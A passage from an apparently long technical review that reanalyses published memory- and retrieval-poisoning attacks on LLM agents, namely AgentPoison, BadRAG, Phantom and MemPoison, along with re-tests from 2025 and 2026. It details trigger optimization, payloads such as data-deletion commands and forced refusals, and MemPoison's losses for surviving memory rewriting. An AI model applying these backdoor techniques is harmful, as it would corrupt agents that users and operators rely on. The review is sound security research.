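| ReAct | Answers questions that take several steps of reasoning, from a set called StrategyQA | About 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | 229 |
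| EHRAgent | Answers questions about health records by writing code | About 700 past tasks | 2 | 100 |

EHRAgent normally starts with four examples in memory and adds more as it works. Chen and colleagues enlarged the memory to 700 examples because almost every attack they tried succeeded when it was so small. A newly installed copy would therefore be an easier target than the one they tested. Even in the enlarged memory, the two planted records exceed the paper's stated limit of 0.1 percent of the store, as would a single record.

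*AgentPoison* tested each of its three agents on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. It paired each model with two encoders, one trained contrastively and one trained end to end with a language model, for twelve settings in all. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) later ran the attack on EHRAgent with newer models, including GPT-5.

Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four baselines: GCG, AutoDAN, corpus poisoning and BadChain. GCG searches for tokens that make a language model produce a chosen output, but it does not optimize for retrieval. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and Chen and colleagues added retrieval to its objective for this test.

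### Retrieval success and end-to-end success

The table shows averages over the twelve settings, in percent. AgentPoison's two success rates are the published averages, and the other figures are calculated from the published results for each setting. Retrieval counted as successful only if every retrieved record was poisoned.

| Attack | Retrieval success | End-to-end success | Change in benign accuracy, in points |
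|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 39.2 | −2.7 |
| BadChain | 27.1 | 41.6 | −3.9 |
| AutoDAN | 47.7 | 43.7 | −5.1 |
| Corpus poisoning | 58.1 | 48.7 | −6.0 |
| AgentPoison | 81.2 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

AgentPoison had the highest retrieval rate in all twelve settings and the highest end-to-end rate in eleven. GCG and BadChain are weak baselines for retrieval because neither is designed to achieve it. Corpus poisoning is a fairer comparison. On the health records with the contrastive encoder, it retrieved poisoned records almost as reliably as AgentPoison but harmed performance on benign queries more.

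AgentPoison's abstract reports an average attack success rate of at least 80 percent "on each agent". This can only refer to retrieval, because no end-to-end rate exceeds 72.5 percent in any setting. Even for retrieval, the claim is true for only two of the three agents. Retrieval success averaged 81.2 percent for the driving agent, 98.4 percent for the healthcare agent and 63.8 percent for the question-answering agent, whose best setting reached 66.7 percent.

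The retrieval criterion is strict because the driving agent uses a language model to pick the most relevant of the k retrieved records, so an attacker can be sure a poisoned record is picked only if all k are poisoned. The strict rate therefore understates how often at least one poisoned record is retrieved.

The end-to-end rates average 57.5 percent for driving, 61.6 percent for health records and 68.5 percent for question answering. The question-answering agent was the hardest to attack at the retrieval stage but has the highest end-to-end rate, which is odd if the poisoned records cause the failures.

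### Benign accuracy, setting by setting

Chen and colleagues report an average benign accuracy loss of 0.74 percent. The table shows each agent's accuracy, in percent, without an attack and with AgentPoison's records in the store.

| Model and encoder | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 91.6 → 91.1 | 66.7 → 65.7 | 73.0 → 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 92.7 → 92.0 | 59.6 → 57.6 | 71.6 → 74.8 |
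| Llama 3, contrastive | 83.6 → 84.0 | 47.5 → 47.5 | 37.7 → 41.0 |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 83.0 → 82.4 | 51.0 → 47.0 | 32.8 → 34.4 |

Accuracy fell in seven settings, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The losses add up to 8.9 points and the gains to 8.5, so the net change is close to zero. The published figure of 0.74 matches the sum of the losses divided by twelve, which suggests that Chen and colleagues counted each gain as no change.

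The largest loss, from 51.0 to 47.0 percent, is about nine of the 229 questions. A score near 50 percent on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the drop could be chance. The gains could also be chance, and there is no obvious reason poisoned records would make an agent better at benign tasks. The paper has no error bars, although the authors answered yes to the conference checklist's question about error bars or similar information.

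The number of healthcare tests is also unclear. If each of 100 queries ran once, every rate would be a whole-number percentage, but almost none is. Nearly all of Llama 3's benign scores on this agent match a whole number of correct answers out of 61, so perhaps only 61 queries counted. In that case, the rise from 37.7 to 41.0 percent would be two more correct answers.

The experiments mostly support the claim that AgentPoison barely affects benign queries. The evidence is strongest for the driving agent, where the clean scores are high and no setting's score changed by more than 0.7 points.

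### What counts as end-to-end success

The main text gives a collision as an example of end-to-end success, but the appendix has the definitions that Chen and colleagues used for scoring:

- For the driving agent, the planned path over the next three seconds differs from the correct path by more than a set threshold. Nothing has to collide.
- For the healthcare agent, the code contains a command to delete data.
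- For the question-answering agent, the final answer is wrong or unhelpful, such as "I don't know".

The last definition is a problem because the agent often gives wrong answers even without an attack. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end encoder, it got 49.0 percent of the questions wrong on a clean store, so an attack that did nothing should score about 49 percent.

BadChain comes close to being that attack. In this setting, only 1.2 percent of its triggered queries retrieved nothing but poisoned records, and the agent never responded to those queries with the target action, a line of reasoning that mentioned the trigger. BadChain's end-to-end success rate was still 45.1 percent. Some other queries may have retrieved a mixture of poisoned and benign records, but the agent's ordinary error rate is higher than 45.1 percent and could account for the score by itself.

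The same correction applies to AgentPoison. The table compares its end-to-end rate on StrategyQA with the percentage of questions the agent got wrong with a clean store.

| Model and encoder | Wrong without an attack | AgentPoison, end-to-end success | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 33.3 | 58.6 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 40.4 | 70.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 52.5 | 72.3 | 19.8 |
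| Llama 3, end-to-end | 49.0 | 72.5 | 23.5 |

AgentPoison raises the agents' error rate by about 25 percentage points on average. But the agents' usual error rate accounts for nearly two thirds of the attack's 68.5 percent average end-to-end success rate. That baseline also explains why the question-answering agent had the highest end-to-end rate despite having the lowest retrieval rate.

AutoDAN scored only 22.7 percent with Llama 3 and the end-to-end encoder, which doesn't fit this reading because it is less than half of the clean error rate. If every wrong answer counted, the agent did far better with AutoDAN's trigger than without any attack, which is hard to believe. The scoring may have been inconsistent, or some runs may have gone wrong in another way.

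### Successes without the target action

The healthcare results with Llama 3 have a different problem. With the end-to-end encoder, AgentPoison's retrieval succeeded in 96.7 percent of tests, and the agent generated the target action, a deletion, in 7.7 percent of those. Yet the end-to-end attack success rate was 68.9 percent. Even if the agent had also generated the target action in every test where retrieval failed, it would have done so in at most 10.7 percent of all tests.

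The same calculation fails in the four settings that combine Llama 3 with either health records or question answering. Ordinary errors explain the difference for question answering, but they shouldn't for health records, because misreading a question wouldn't lead an agent to delete anything. In those settings, Llama 3 may have copied the deletion command from the poisoned examples without first writing the sentence that counted as the target action.

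Failed tasks may have counted as successes here too, since the agent's clean error rate in this setting was 67.2 percent, close to 68.9. But this can't have been a general rule either, because BadChain scored only 13.1 percent with the same model and encoder.

For driving, AgentPoison does not report how often the planned path crosses the threshold without an attack. With Llama 3 and the contrastive encoder, GCG had a retrieval success rate of 12.5 percent but an end-to-end success rate of 42.5 percent. The difference might be due to partly poisoned retrievals, the planner's ordinary errors, or the effect of garbled text in the middle of a driving description.

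Running the triggered queries against a clean store would separate these causes, because any failures there would come from the trigger text or the agent itself, not the poisoned records. Chen and colleagues do not report this control.

### How later papers count success

Several papers from 2026 use stricter measures. One of them, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, runs each task with an empty memory and again after the attack. It counts the attack as successful only if the first run was safe and the second produced the attacker's target action. It does not compare its rates with AgentPoison's, partly because the two measure success differently.

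Under a rule like that, AgentPoison's 72.5 percent on StrategyQA would fall to between 23.5 and 51.0 percent. At most 49.0 points of it can come from questions the agent would have got wrong anyway, which leaves at least 23.5. The attack also can't spoil more than the 51.0 percent of questions that the agent got right.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes "strict success", where the planted value appears in the answer, from "disruption", which requires only that the true value is missing. AgentPoison's measure for question answering is much closer to disruption.

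A paper can also report the clean rate next to the poisoned one, which shows how much the poison added. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated PoisonedRAG's attack on HotpotQA with a small Mistral model. The attacker's answer appeared in 19 percent of cases on the clean store, 80 percent with one poisoned text and 100 percent with five.

*Hidden in Memory* calculates its end-to-end rate by multiplying the success rates for writing, retrieval and use, so a memory that the agent never retrieves can't contribute. Chen and colleagues skip the writing stage and place the records in the store themselves. Multiplying their success rates for the other two stages, retrieval and target action, gives an average of 48.9 percent over the twelve settings. That is probably a better estimate than 62.6 percent of how often the attack worked as designed, though it leaves out partly poisoned retrievals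 and doesn't measure what happened after the agent chose the action.

### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues also removed the four losses one at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive encoder. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Retrieval, driving | Retrieval, questions | Retrieval, health | End-to-end, driving | End-to-end, questions | End-to-end, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
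| Full attack | 80.0 | 65.5 | 98.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4 | 25.5 | 65.6 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| Without compactness | 63.0 | 38.6 | 82.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| Without target action | 81.3 | 57.1 | 90.2 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 83.6 |
| Without coherence | 83.5 | 67.7 | 95.4 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 70.5 |

Uniqueness matters most for retrieval on all three agents, and compactness comes second. This is good evidence for the main idea of the attack.

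In AgentPoison's results, removing uniqueness lowered benign accuracy more than removing compactness did. The drops were 3.3 points versus 1.0 for driving, 8.6 versus 2.9 for questions, and 7.3 versus 0.4 for health records. This matches trigger D in the circle example but contradicts the paper's claim that benign accuracy is more sensitive to compactness.

Removing the target action loss lowered the share of successful retrievals that led to the target action by only 6.7 points for the driving agent and by less than 1.5 for the others. On the health records, removing it raised the end-to-end rate, the outcome an attacker cares about, from 58.3 to 83.6 percent. Chen and colleagues don't discuss why the full attack did so much worse there. The poisoned examples may already steer GPT-3.5 so reliably that the extra constraint only narrows the choice of triggers.

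Optimizing triggers for coherence slightly reduced the attack's retrieval success on two agents but made the triggered queries read more naturally. Without it, the queries' average perplexity rose from 14.8 to 36.6 for the driving agent and from 505 to 955 for the health records agent, but only from 76.6 to 81.8 for the question-answering agent.

### One record or one token

The average retrieval success rate was 62.0 percent with a single planted record and 79.0 percent with a single-token trigger. These tests presumably used the driving agent, because benign accuracy stayed at 90 percent or higher and no other agent had clean scores that high.

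The paper's introduction combines the two results, describing a high success rate with one planted record and a one-token trigger. The project page by Chen and colleagues puts that rate at 60 percent or more. The published experiments don't include this combination. One used a single record with a four-token trigger, and the other used a one-token trigger with 32 planted records. The combination would probably do worse than either, because it weakens both parts of the attack at once.

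Both figures are retrieval rates. With only one poisoned record, as in the first, the retrieved records can all be poisoned only when k is 1. Either the agent retrieved a single record in this test, or the retrieval criterion was looser than in the main results.

### Altered triggers

An attacker may not always be able to get the exact trigger into a query. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues left the poisoned records unchanged and altered the trigger in the query by adding three random letters, adding a word, or having GPT-3.5 reword it. The table shows the results in percent.

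| Trigger in the query | Retrieval, driving | Retrieval, questions | Retrieval, health | End-to-end, driving | End-to-end, questions | End-to-end, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80.0 | 65.5 | 98.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Three letters added | 46.9 | 84.9 | 90.3 | 45.0 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| One word added | 78.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 62.4 | 57.2 |
| Reworded | 66.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 49.7 | 58.1 | 50.0 |

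On the driving agent, adding stray letters to the trigger cut retrieval by 33 points, while adding a word had little effect. Chen and colleagues explain that a few letters can break several tokens, which changes the encoder's input more than an extra word does. A typing error could therefore stop the attack on this agent more easily than a deliberate rewording.

The question-answering results are hard to accept. Every alteration to the trigger raised retrieval by 19 to 27 points, even though the poisoned keys still contained the original trigger. Benign accuracy was 49.6 to 52.1 percent in these runs, compared with 65.7 percent in the main results. Altering the trigger can't affect queries that don't contain it, so something else must have differed between the two experiments, perhaps the number of records retrieved or the set of questions. Without an exact-trigger result from the same set-up,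 these figures don't show how altering the trigger affects the attack on this agent.

The healthcare results have no such discrepancy, and the attack held up well there. This is a little surprising for the reworded version, because the healthcare trigger was two unrelated words with little meaning to preserve.

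## Re-tests by other researchers, 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues did not compare AgentPoison with BadRAG or Phantom, and each 2024 paper used its own questions, retrievers and definition of success. Other researchers later tested some of these attacks together, on systems the original teams had not chosen.

### The 2025 benchmark

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran 13 poisoning attacks on the same RAG system. The system retrieved texts with Contriever, ranked them by cosine similarity and gave the top five to GPT-4o-mini. The questions came from five standard sets, with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts.

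The team adapted all three trigger attacks to make the model answer "I don't know" whenever the trigger appears. For AgentPoison, they optimized a trigger string for retrieval and joined it to an instruction to refuse. For BadRAG, they fitted a passage to a fixed trigger and added text meant to set off the model's safety training. Their version of Phantom closely resembles BadRAG but uses Phantom's loss.

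The table gives success rates in percent and includes two attacks that use no trigger. JamInject plants a copy of the target question with an instruction to refuse. PoisonedRAG, here without access to the retriever, is meant to produce a false answer.

| Question set | AgentPoison | BadRAG | Phantom | JamInject | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99 | 35 | 0 | 85 | 62 |
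| HotpotQA | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 81 |
| MS MARCO | 100 | 6 | 0 | 68 | 81 |
| BoolQ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 65 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 91 |

AgentPoison's figure for BoolQ comes from the paper's appendix, because the main table appears to swap its success rate and accuracy.

AgentPoison matched or beat JamInject and PoisonedRAG, which use no triggers, and it needed far fewer planted texts. Its retrieval score was perfect on all five sets, so at k = 5, five poisoned texts filled the whole context. The same five texts worked for all 100 test questions, whereas the other two attacks need separate texts for each question.

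But the attacker has to alter queries to deliver AgentPoison's trigger, and the benchmark's threat model assumes that the attacker can't do this. Zhang and colleagues excluded another attack because it has the same requirement.

Adding a trigger can also make a model refuse when there is no poison. This happened so often that the team had to choose separate questions for the trigger attacks, using only those that the unpoisoned system still answered. This selection provides a control that Chen and colleagues' tests lacked, but only for the default system. With ANCE as the retriever, BadRAG and Phantom each scored 35 percent even though almost none of their texts were retrieved.

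### Why BadRAG and Phantom failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results for BadRAG and Phantom to cosine similarity. When they ranked texts by dot product instead, BadRAG succeeded on 81 percent of triggered queries from Natural Questions, 77 percent from HotpotQA and 72 percent from MS MARCO. Phantom succeeded on 97 percent in each of the three sets. AgentPoison's rate on Natural Questions was 99 percent with either measure.

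The cause is probably vector length, as in corpus poisoning. In the earlier example, a poisoned passage with a vector of length 3 outranked every normal passage by dot product, despite pointing 60 degrees away from the query. Its cosine is 0.5, so under cosine similarity it would rank below a normal passage at 40 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.77. AgentPoison puts the same string in the query and the record, which presumably makes their vectors point in similar directions, so the record doesn't need a long vector.

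The high rates for BadRAG and Phantom therefore depend on the similarity measure, which the operator chooses. It isn't clear whether the team refitted the passages for cosine similarity. If they didn't, an attacker who knew which measure the system used might succeed more often.

### Competition from close matches

Zhang and colleagues cut AgentPoison's success rate on the Natural Questions store from 99 to 5 percent by adding 500 texts to the 2.7 million already there. For each test question, they had GPT-4o-mini write five texts that supported the correct answer, and they put the question itself at the start of each. On the other four sets, AgentPoison's success rate fell to 3 percent or less. PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed higher, at 11 to 35 percent.

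A text that copies the question is about as close a match as possible, and a triggered query still contains the question. The team suggests that operators could protect a store by adding more correct texts. That seems optimistic, because an operator can't write five texts in advance for every question in the user's exact words. The result may matter more for an agent that handles many nearly identical tasks, since its memory would already hold close benign matches.

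### More elaborate RAG designs

The benchmark also tested the attacks on six designs that change how the system searches or answers. The table gives the percentage success rates on Natural Questions.

| Design | Main change | AgentPoison | JamInject | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | None | 99 | 85 | 62 |
| AAR | Uses a retriever adapted to work with many language models | 51 | 87 | 66 |
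| SuRe | Drafts several answers and picks the best supported | 26 | 47 | 48 |
| Adaptive-RAG | Uses a classifier to decide whether to search | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| IRCoT | Searches repeatedly until it finds an answer | 100 | 85 | 60 |
| FLARE | Searches only if the model is unsure of its first answer | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| RQRAG | Splits and clarifies the question | 6 | 2 | 70 |

FLARE avoids most poison by not searching, but this lowers its accuracy. Under AgentPoison it answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 97 percent for plain RAG without an attack.

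RQRAG seems to resist planted refusals in general. Its query rewriting could remove AgentPoison's trigger, but JamInject has no trigger and did even worse against RQRAG. PoisonedRAG did slightly better against RQRAG than against plain RAG.

The trigger attacks failed completely in a chat version of the system, which rewrote the user's last message as a full question before searching. AgentPoison nominally scored 29 to 72 percent across seven language models, but its retrieval score was zero with all seven, so its planted texts can't have caused the refusals counted in that score. PoisonedRAG's texts still made up about two thirds of the search results.

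Zhang and colleagues also repeated AgentPoison's question-answering test with newer models, again with "I do not know" as the target. The success rate ranged from 4 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83 percent with GPT-4o, so their statement that the attack achieves strong success rates on agents is too broad. The Claude agent answered only 37 percent of the questions correctly, so most of its answers were neither correct nor the planted refusal. Chen and colleagues counted any wrong or unhelpful answer as a success, which would have raised the rate for Claude from 4 percent to 63 percent.

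### Testing with and without the trigger

A re-test can also understate an attack by leaving out the trigger. Gowda (2026) writes in *MEMSAD* (mainly about a detector for poisoned records) that earlier reproductions of AgentPoison used queries without the trigger, but does not name those reproductions. The attack retrieved a poisoned record for 25 percent of queries without the trigger, and for 100 percent when the trigger was added as Chen and colleagues specify. The trigger raised the cosine similarity between query and poisoned record from about 0.45 to 0.78.

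A perfect backdoor would score zero on plain queries, because any retrieval of the poisoned text without the trigger is accidental and could expose the attack. The 25 percent on the plain test is therefore better read as a rate of accidental retrieval than as a low success rate for the backdoor.

This leak is probably larger than AgentPoison's usual design would produce. Gowda built the poisoned records from a passage near the centre of the target queries, so the records were fairly close to those queries even without the trigger. Benign accuracy on 100 other queries was still 100 percent.

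The corrected test assumes that the trigger is already in the query. Gowda notes that this requires access to the query channel as well as the store, for instance by controlling the user interface or by prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). The 100 percent rate therefore applies only to triggered queries. If an attacker got the trigger into one query in 50, the attack would reach at most 2 percent of all queries, plus any accidental retrievals.

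Retrieval also led to the attacker's action much less often than the paper's main results suggest. GPT-4o-mini carried out the action after 20 percent of successful retrievals when it could only write text, and after 48 percent when it had tools. The paper's end-to-end rate of 68 percent instead uses a figure projected from Chen and colleagues' results.

### One poisoned record among 2,000

Wang and colleagues used a harder retrieval test. They planted one poisoned record among 2,000 benign ones and counted retrieval as successful only if the poisoned record ranked first. The store saved text verbatim. They tested a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent on 100 questions each. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for the three agents in that order.

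| Attack | Poisoned record ranked first | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93 / 93 / 87 |
| AgentPoison | 83 / 59 / 43 | 72 / 51 / 43 | 92 / 90 / 86 |
| Dong and colleagues' attack | 45 / 6 / 36 | 45 / 6 / 29 | 46 / 82 / 44 |
| MemPoison's trigger, simply joined to the payload | 97 / 50 / 67 | 91 / 48 / 65 | 92 / 93 / 87 |
| MemPoison | 100 / 94 / 92 | 99 / 94 / 92 | 90 / 90 / 88 |

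AgentPoison's benign accuracy was within three points of the clean level, a difference of at most three questions per agent, which could easily be chance. The attack by Dong and colleagues roughly halved benign accuracy on two of the agents, because benign queries also retrieved its records. This makes AgentPoison's result more convincing, since it shows that the test could detect when benign queries retrieve poisoned records.

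The comparison is less reliable as a ranking of the attacks, because Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison themselves and were promoting a competing method. They optimized MemPoison's trigger on data for the personal assistant. If they did the same for AgentPoison, that could explain why AgentPoison worked best on that agent. When they simply joined MemPoison's trigger to the payload, the attack beat AgentPoison on two agents but did worse on the medical one.

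### Why the retrieval rates differ

AgentPoison's retrieval rate ranges from 43 to 100 percent across these tests and Chen and colleagues' own single-record test. Much of the difference comes from how many records the attacker planted and what counted as success.

| Test | Benign records | Poisoned records | Measure of retrieval | AgentPoison's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one record | About 23,000, if on the driving agent | 1 | Every retrieved record is poisoned | 62% |
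| Zhang and colleagues, Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 5 | Share of the top five that is poisoned | 100% |
| Gowda | 1,000 | 5 | At least one of the top five is poisoned | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | 1 | The poisoned record ranks first | 43 to 83% |

In the two tests that used one record, Wang and colleagues' three rates average 62 percent, the same as Chen and colleagues' figure. The exact match is partly luck, since the agents and data differ, but about 60 percent seems a fair expectation when a single record has to rank first.

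Planting more poisoned records helps an attacker a great deal if only one has to be retrieved. Suppose each of five records independently has a 60 percent chance of reaching the top five. At least one would do so for 99 percent of queries, but all five would for only 8 percent. Real poisoned records share a trigger and tend to succeed or fail together, so the gap between those two figures is usually smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all five were retrieved every time.

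The effect of k on the final answer depends on what else is in the store. Wang and colleagues found that, with five poisoned records in the store, a larger k brought every attack's retrieval rate close to 100 percent. But the end-to-end success of the weaker attacks peaked at about k = 5 and then fell, because every further record retrieved was benign. Zhang and colleagues found that k made little difference to most attacks on the original Natural Questions store, where the extra texts were mostly irrelevant and gave the model no better answer.

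End-to-end results vary even with the same language model. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentPoison caused refusals for 99 percent of triggered queries in plain RAG but only 35 percent in the question-answering agent. The same model acted on 20 or 48 percent of Gowda's retrieved records, depending on whether it had tools. Wang and colleagues apparently also used GPT-4o-mini, and at least 86 percent of their successful retrievals led to the planted response. An end-to-end rate therefore depends as much on the planted request and the surrounding system as on the trigger.

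The re-tests most strongly support the finding that an optimized trigger can retrieve a planted record if the trigger reaches the retriever intact, the store keeps text verbatim, and no benign record is an unusually close match. The evidence that benign queries stay unaffected is weaker. Zhang and colleagues scored the trigger attacks only on triggered queries, so the independent support for that claim comes from tests by Gowda and by Wang and colleagues on much smaller stores.

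## MemPoison, 2026: triggers for agents that rewrite their memories

AgentPoison works only if the planted record still contains the trigger when a triggered query arrives. A store that saves text verbatim keeps the trigger, but a selective memory may lose it because a language model selects and rewords the parts of a conversation to store. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues found that this rewriting defeats earlier triggers almost completely on some systems, and they designed a trigger to survive it.

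### How a selective memory stores a conversation

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step process for updating memory. After each exchange, a language model reads the new messages, a summary of the conversation and several recent messages, and writes out the facts worth keeping. Mem0 then uses embeddings to find memories similar to each fact, and the language model decides whether to add the fact, combine it with an existing memory, delete a memory it contradicts, or do nothing.

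LangMem, a memory component for agents built with the LangChain software, works in a similar way. An example in LangChain's *Memory API Reference* turns "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" into "User prefers dark mode for all applications". Such rewording keeps the meaning but can break a trigger that depends on particular tokens.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) rewrites less, storing each interaction as a note that keeps the original text and adds keywords, tags and a description from a language model. The note's embedding covers all of this text, so the additions can shift the embedding even though the original words are still there. The system may also revise the keywords, tags and descriptions of similar older notes when it adds a new one.

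### Three ways to lose a trigger

AgentPoison joins its trigger directly to the payload, which is the planted content meant to change the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe three ways this fails in a selective memory:

- The language model drops the trigger because it seems irrelevant to the rest of the message.
- The model keeps the trigger and the payload but stores them as separate facts.
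- The model rewords the trigger, so it no longer matches the one in the query.

On the circle used earlier, suppose a triggered query is at 115 degrees and the complete poisoned record would be at 120. Without the trigger, the payload might be at 340 degrees. At k = 2, the query would then retrieve the benign records at 0 and 40 degrees. If the memory stores the trigger as a separate record at 120 degrees, the query retrieves that record first, but it contains nothing harmful.

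The table compares AgentPoison's results on these systems with those on the verbatim store described earlier. Each cell gives the percentages for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order.

| Memory | Trigger and payload both stored | Poisoned record ranked first | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim store | 100 / 100 / 100 | 83 / 59 / 43 | 72 / 51 / 43 |
| A-Mem | 87 / 12 / 32 | 54 / 10 / 11 | 31 / 8 / 6 |
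| LangMem | 63 / 79 / 46 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| Mem0 | 57 / 7 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 |

The attack failed at different points on Mem0 and LangMem. On Mem0, the medical and financial agents rarely stored both parts. LangMem stored both parts in 46 to 79 percent of attempts, but the poisoned record almost never ranked first, which suggests that splitting or rewording was the main problem there.

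When Wang and colleagues planted the payload without a trigger, all three memory systems stored it in at least 87 percent of attempts, so they were not rejecting the payload itself. However, it never ranked first for a triggered query.

The attack by Dong and colleagues also did poorly, with end-to-end success between 1 and 26 percent on the three systems. It plants a chain of reasoning, and the extraction step can discard parts of the chain or scatter them across several records.

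The near-zero rates apply to an attacker who can only talk to the agent, because Wang and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation. In Chen and colleagues' original design, the attacker writes directly to the store, which would bypass the extraction step. These results therefore don't show that Mem0 would resist the original attack.

The low storage rates on A-Mem are also odd, because that system is supposed to keep the original text. Yang and colleagues found at least a fragment of their planted instruction in nearly every A-Mem run. Looking for fragments is a looser test, but a note that keeps the whole message should pass the stricter test too. Perhaps Wang and colleagues used a version that extracted facts before creating the notes, or checked only the parts the language model wrote.

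### How MemPoison keeps the trigger and payload together

MemPoison's attacker can talk to the agent but can't edit its memory directly. This is enough to reach other users if they share the assistant and its memory. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up shared context. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would have to hide the malicious text in a document or web page that the victim's agent reads. The experiments cover only attacks through conversation.

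The attack changes the planted text in three ways. First, GPT-4 writes a statement that makes the payload depend on the trigger, so a model that extracts facts is more likely to store both in one record as a single fact.

Second, the trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organization. A model that rewords a sentence usually leaves names alone, because changing a name changes the fact. The attacker uses a separate neural network that recognizes names and minimizes

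L_ent = −average of log p(this token belongs to a name)

The average covers the trigger's tokens in a set of sample statements. The loss is 2.30 if the network gives every token a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if it gives every token a probability of 0.9.

Third, as in AgentPoison, the trigger pulls any text that contains it into a small region away from the benign records. Let x_1 to x_B be sample texts joined to the trigger, m their mean embedding, and c_1 to c_N the cluster centres of the benign records. The concentration and separation losses are

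L_conc = (1/B) Σ_i |E(x_i) − m|²

L_iso = (1/(BN)) Σ_i Σ_n max(0, δ − |E(x_i) − c_n|)

Here E is the encoder and δ is a safety margin. A cluster centre adds to the separation loss only if it is closer than δ.

### How the losses differ from AgentPoison's

The concentration loss is AgentPoison's compactness loss with the distances squared, which penalizes outliers more. Suppose four triggered texts are at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 from their mean. AgentPoison's loss is 0.15, the same as if all four were at 0.15. MemPoison's loss is 0.030, compared with 0.0225 if all four were at 0.15. Outliers matter to an attacker with a single poisoned record because a query far from the others may not retrieve that record.

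The separation loss changes more. In the earlier example with benign centres at 0, 20, 40 and 190 degrees, AgentPoison's uniqueness loss ranks a trigger at 190 degrees above a better one at 110 because it averages the distances. With a margin of 1, MemPoison's separation loss is 0.25 at 190 degrees and 0 at 110, so it ranks the better trigger first.

This advantage depends on the margin. If every vector has length 1, no distance can exceed 2. A margin of 2 would therefore make the separation loss equal to AgentPoison's uniqueness loss plus a constant, and minimizing it would again select the trigger at 190 degrees.

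MemPoison has no target action loss, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's language model to optimize the trigger. It also has no perplexity limit, although making the trigger resemble a name probably has some of the same effect.

AgentPoison shortlists tokens using gradients from the retrieval objective, while MemPoison uses gradients from the name-recognition network. MemPoison then runs the candidates through the encoder and keeps the one with the best combined concentration and separation loss. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to an encoder, but this procedure needs only the encoder's output. Keeping the encoder's weights private may therefore protect less against MemPoison than against AgentPoison, though they don't test this.

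### Results on the three memory systems

The attacker planted one record among 2,000 benign ones, as in the test on a verbatim store, here in a single exchange. The table gives MemPoison's results in percent for the personal, medical and financial agents.

| Memory | Trigger and payload both stored | Poisoned record ranked first | End-to-end success | Benign accuracy, clean | Benign accuracy, poisoned |
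|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100 / 98 / 100 | 93 / 94 / 91 | 89 / 90 / 90 | 91 / 87 / 87 | 87 / 89 / 88 |
| LangMem | 91 / 100 / 99 | 90 / 79 / 80 | 83 / 77 / 79 | 94 / 86 / 86 | 94 / 84 / 87 |
| Mem0 | 98 / 94 / 97 | 98 / 94 / 95 | 95 / 94 / 91 | 93 / 94 / 91 | 96 / 96 / 89 |

On Mem0, almost every poisoned record that reached the memory ranked first for triggered queries. The medical and financial results are more impressive than the personal ones, because Wang and colleagues optimized the trigger only on the personal assistant's data. LangMem was somewhat more resistant. Its medical and financial agents stored nearly every poisoned record, but about a fifth of triggered queries didn't return the poisoned record first.

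Accuracy on benign questions changed by −4 to +3 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions per agent. The paper doesn't report how often benign queries retrieved the poisoned record, and an agent might retrieve it and still answer correctly. The evidence that the attack is stealthy is therefore less direct than the evidence that it succeeds.

The end-to-end rate varied modestly across seven language models, from 82 percent with Qwen3-max to 95 percent with GPT-4o-mini. As the memory grew from 1,000 to 7,000 benign records, the single poisoned record still ranked first for more than 95 percent of triggered queries.

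### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the attack one at a time. The results below are for Mem0, in percent.

| Version | Trigger and payload both stored | Poisoned record ranked first | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 98 / 94 / 97 | 98 / 94 / 95 | 95 / 94 / 91 |
| Without the connecting statement | 50 / 58 / 49 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Without the name loss | 88 / 82 / 92 | 72 / 40 / 65 | 68 / 36 / 62 |
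| Without concentration | 96 / 93 / 97 | 56 / 30 / 24 | 54 / 30 / 21 |
| Without separation | 98 / 92 / 95 | 78 / 63 / 33 | 75 / 62 / 32 |

Without the connecting statement, the same optimized trigger reached the memory about half the time but never retrieved the payload, because a well-placed embedding doesn't help if the payload is in another record.

Concentration mattered more than separation on all three agents. The order was reversed in AgentPoison's tests, where uniqueness mattered more than compactness. The reason isn't clear, because the two teams used different encoders, losses and definitions of retrieval success.

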